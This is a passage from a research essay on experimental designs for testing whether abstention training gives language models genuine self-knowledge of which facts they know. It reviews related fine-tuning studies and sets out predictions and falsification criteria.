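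A possible solution is to store the facts in LoRA weights, which researchers can add to a model and later detach. They could make two sets of these weights about the same 1,000 people. For each person, one set would contain the birthplace and the other the year of birth, and which set contains which would vary from person to person. The model would go through abstention training on unrelated questions with the first set attached, and then researchers would swap in the second. The swap would replace 1,000 facts with 1,000 others while keeping every name familiar to the model.

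Nobody appears to have tried this. The second set might work badly with weights that have changed since the researchers made it, and they would have to confirm that the swap worked by forcing the model to answer.

### The nearest published experiments

*Looking Inward* includes a version of the test applied to behaviour. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own replies, then changed those replies by fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. Introspection would produce this pattern. But the fine-tuning may have made certain words more likely in both the model's replies and its predictions, in which case the predictions would have followed the new behaviour without introspection.

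In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. They then asked it what its first or second word would be, a kind of question it had not seen in training. Its predictions improved. But the training had linked each prompt to a word, and the test allowed only the 50 words used as labels, so the model could have succeeded by producing the linked word whenever it saw the prompt.

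*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* comes closest to testing factual knowledge. The researchers taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model half of a set of question-and-answer pairs about invented events. They then trained it to say whether it knew an answer, using only real trivia. On the invented questions, its d′ (the distance between the bell curves for known and unknown questions) rose from 0.20 to 0.65, which corresponds to an AUROC rising from about 0.56 to 0.68.

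The result is encouraging but weak. The researchers taught the facts before the self-knowledge training rather than after it, and the model had seen the taught questions word for word, so it could have recognised the wording. The model's yes-or-no replies also matched its actual results on only 49% of the questions, almost exactly the share it got wrong. With a d′ of 0.65, the match could be that low only if the model said "no" nearly every time, in which case the improvement depends on a few "yes" replies.

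### Side effects of teaching facts

Teaching a model new facts can destroy the abstention that researchers want to study. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on invented facts or on recent news. These were ordinary chat models that could already decline questions about things they didn't know. After full fine-tuning they had learned the new facts almost perfectly, but human judges found that they no longer admitted ignorance on any of the unanswerable test questions. With LoRA, they did so on 0–15%. One copy of Llama, asked whose death Kevin Farrell announced in April 2025, named Ringo Starr. (It was Pope Francis.)

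In the coin-toss experiment, this damage would reduce abstention on both taught and untaught facts, so nobody should mistake it for self-knowledge. It could still ruin the test, because a model that never abstains can't abstain less on taught facts than on untaught ones.

The method that Shen and colleagues propose kept appropriate abstention at 95–100%. It trains only a fifth of the model's weights. It also puts an invented name into each training example and teaches the model to respond as it did before fine-tuning. The method is good for most purposes, but the invented names are a problem here. The original model declines to answer about them, so these examples act as abstention labels. In the one case that Shen and colleagues tested, training a fifth of the weights without the invented names kept abstention at 81%, which should be enough.

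Mixing in examples of abstention would spoil the test in the same way. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that taught 150 facts to Llama 3.1 8B along with such examples. As the examples' share of the data rose from 10% to 50%, the abstention rate increased by nearly 53% and accuracy fell by 6.2%. The paper also found that four to six articles, or about 4,000–6,000 words, were enough for a model to learn the basic facts about an event. At that rate, teaching facts about 1,000 people would take 4–6 million words, which another language model would have to write.

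*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) also found that fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged what a model had learned about earlier ones, and that mixing in old material only partly prevented this. Researchers therefore need to force the model to answer again after teaching it new facts, to see which old ones it has lost. The damage also provides a crude test of removing knowledge, because researchers can check whether the model now declines questions it used to answer correctly. However, the lost facts are not a random sample and may mostly be obscure ones.

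### What each explanation predicts

| What training produced | Comparison of the four copies | AUROC at equal difficulty and topic | After the facts change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold shift | All rank questions as the untrained baseline does | Same as the baseline | Adjusts only as much as the baseline |
| Shared difficulty | Difficulty labels work at least as well as own labels | About 0.5 | Declines new facts and still tries to answer removed ones |
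| Learned profile | Own labels work best, but the outside classifier does as well | About 0.5 | Declines new facts and still tries to answer removed ones |
| Item-level self-knowledge | Own labels work best, or all four copies tie | Above 0.5, and above the outside classifier | Answers new facts and declines removed ones |

A real model will probably show a mixture of both effects, so the size of each matters. If it declined 90% of the questions before the teaching and now declines 60% of those whose answers it has learned and can recall, it has gone a third of the way towards perfect adjustment, which would mean declining none of them.

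### Results that would count against each view

Researchers should set their standards before seeing any results, including the standard for finding no difference. Asaria and colleagues recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether a difference is small enough to ignore. Suppose researchers treat AUROC differences below 0.02 as negligible. With a standard error of 0.008, the 90% interval extends about 0.013 either way, so they can declare two copies equivalent only if the measured difference is below about 0.007. Ten thousand questions would therefore barely be enough to show that any benefit from own labels is negligible.

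The question-difficulty view would be seriously weakened if a trained model declined taught facts at least ten percentage points less often than other facts about the same people, and if the drop occurred mainly on facts it could recall. A better AUROC with the model's own labels would not be enough alone, because a profile could also produce it.

The self-knowledge view would fail if the model recalled most of the taught facts when forced to answer but declined them about as often as the untaught ones, with the interval for the difference between the two rates staying within five percentage points of zero. Researchers would also need to test whether the model's answer probabilities or a probe on its activations separated the two groups of facts. If either did, the information was available and abstention training had failed to connect it to the model's decision to decline.

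The view that self-knowledge depends on the subject would lose support if the model's own labels beat the outside classifier by as much in mathematics as in factual recall, or beat it in neither. The label comparison tests this better than the teaching experiment, because there is no obvious way to teach a model the answer to one mathematics problem without teaching it a method that helps with others.

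The prompted baseline matters most for deciding whether training teaches self-knowledge. There is evidence that models act on their own confidence without abstention training, so the baseline should already answer questions about some of the newly taught facts and decline questions about the untaught ones. If it adjusts as much as the trained model does at the same abstention rate, the model has self-knowledge but did not get it from abstention training. If only the trained model adjusts, training either created the confidence signal or taught the model to use it.
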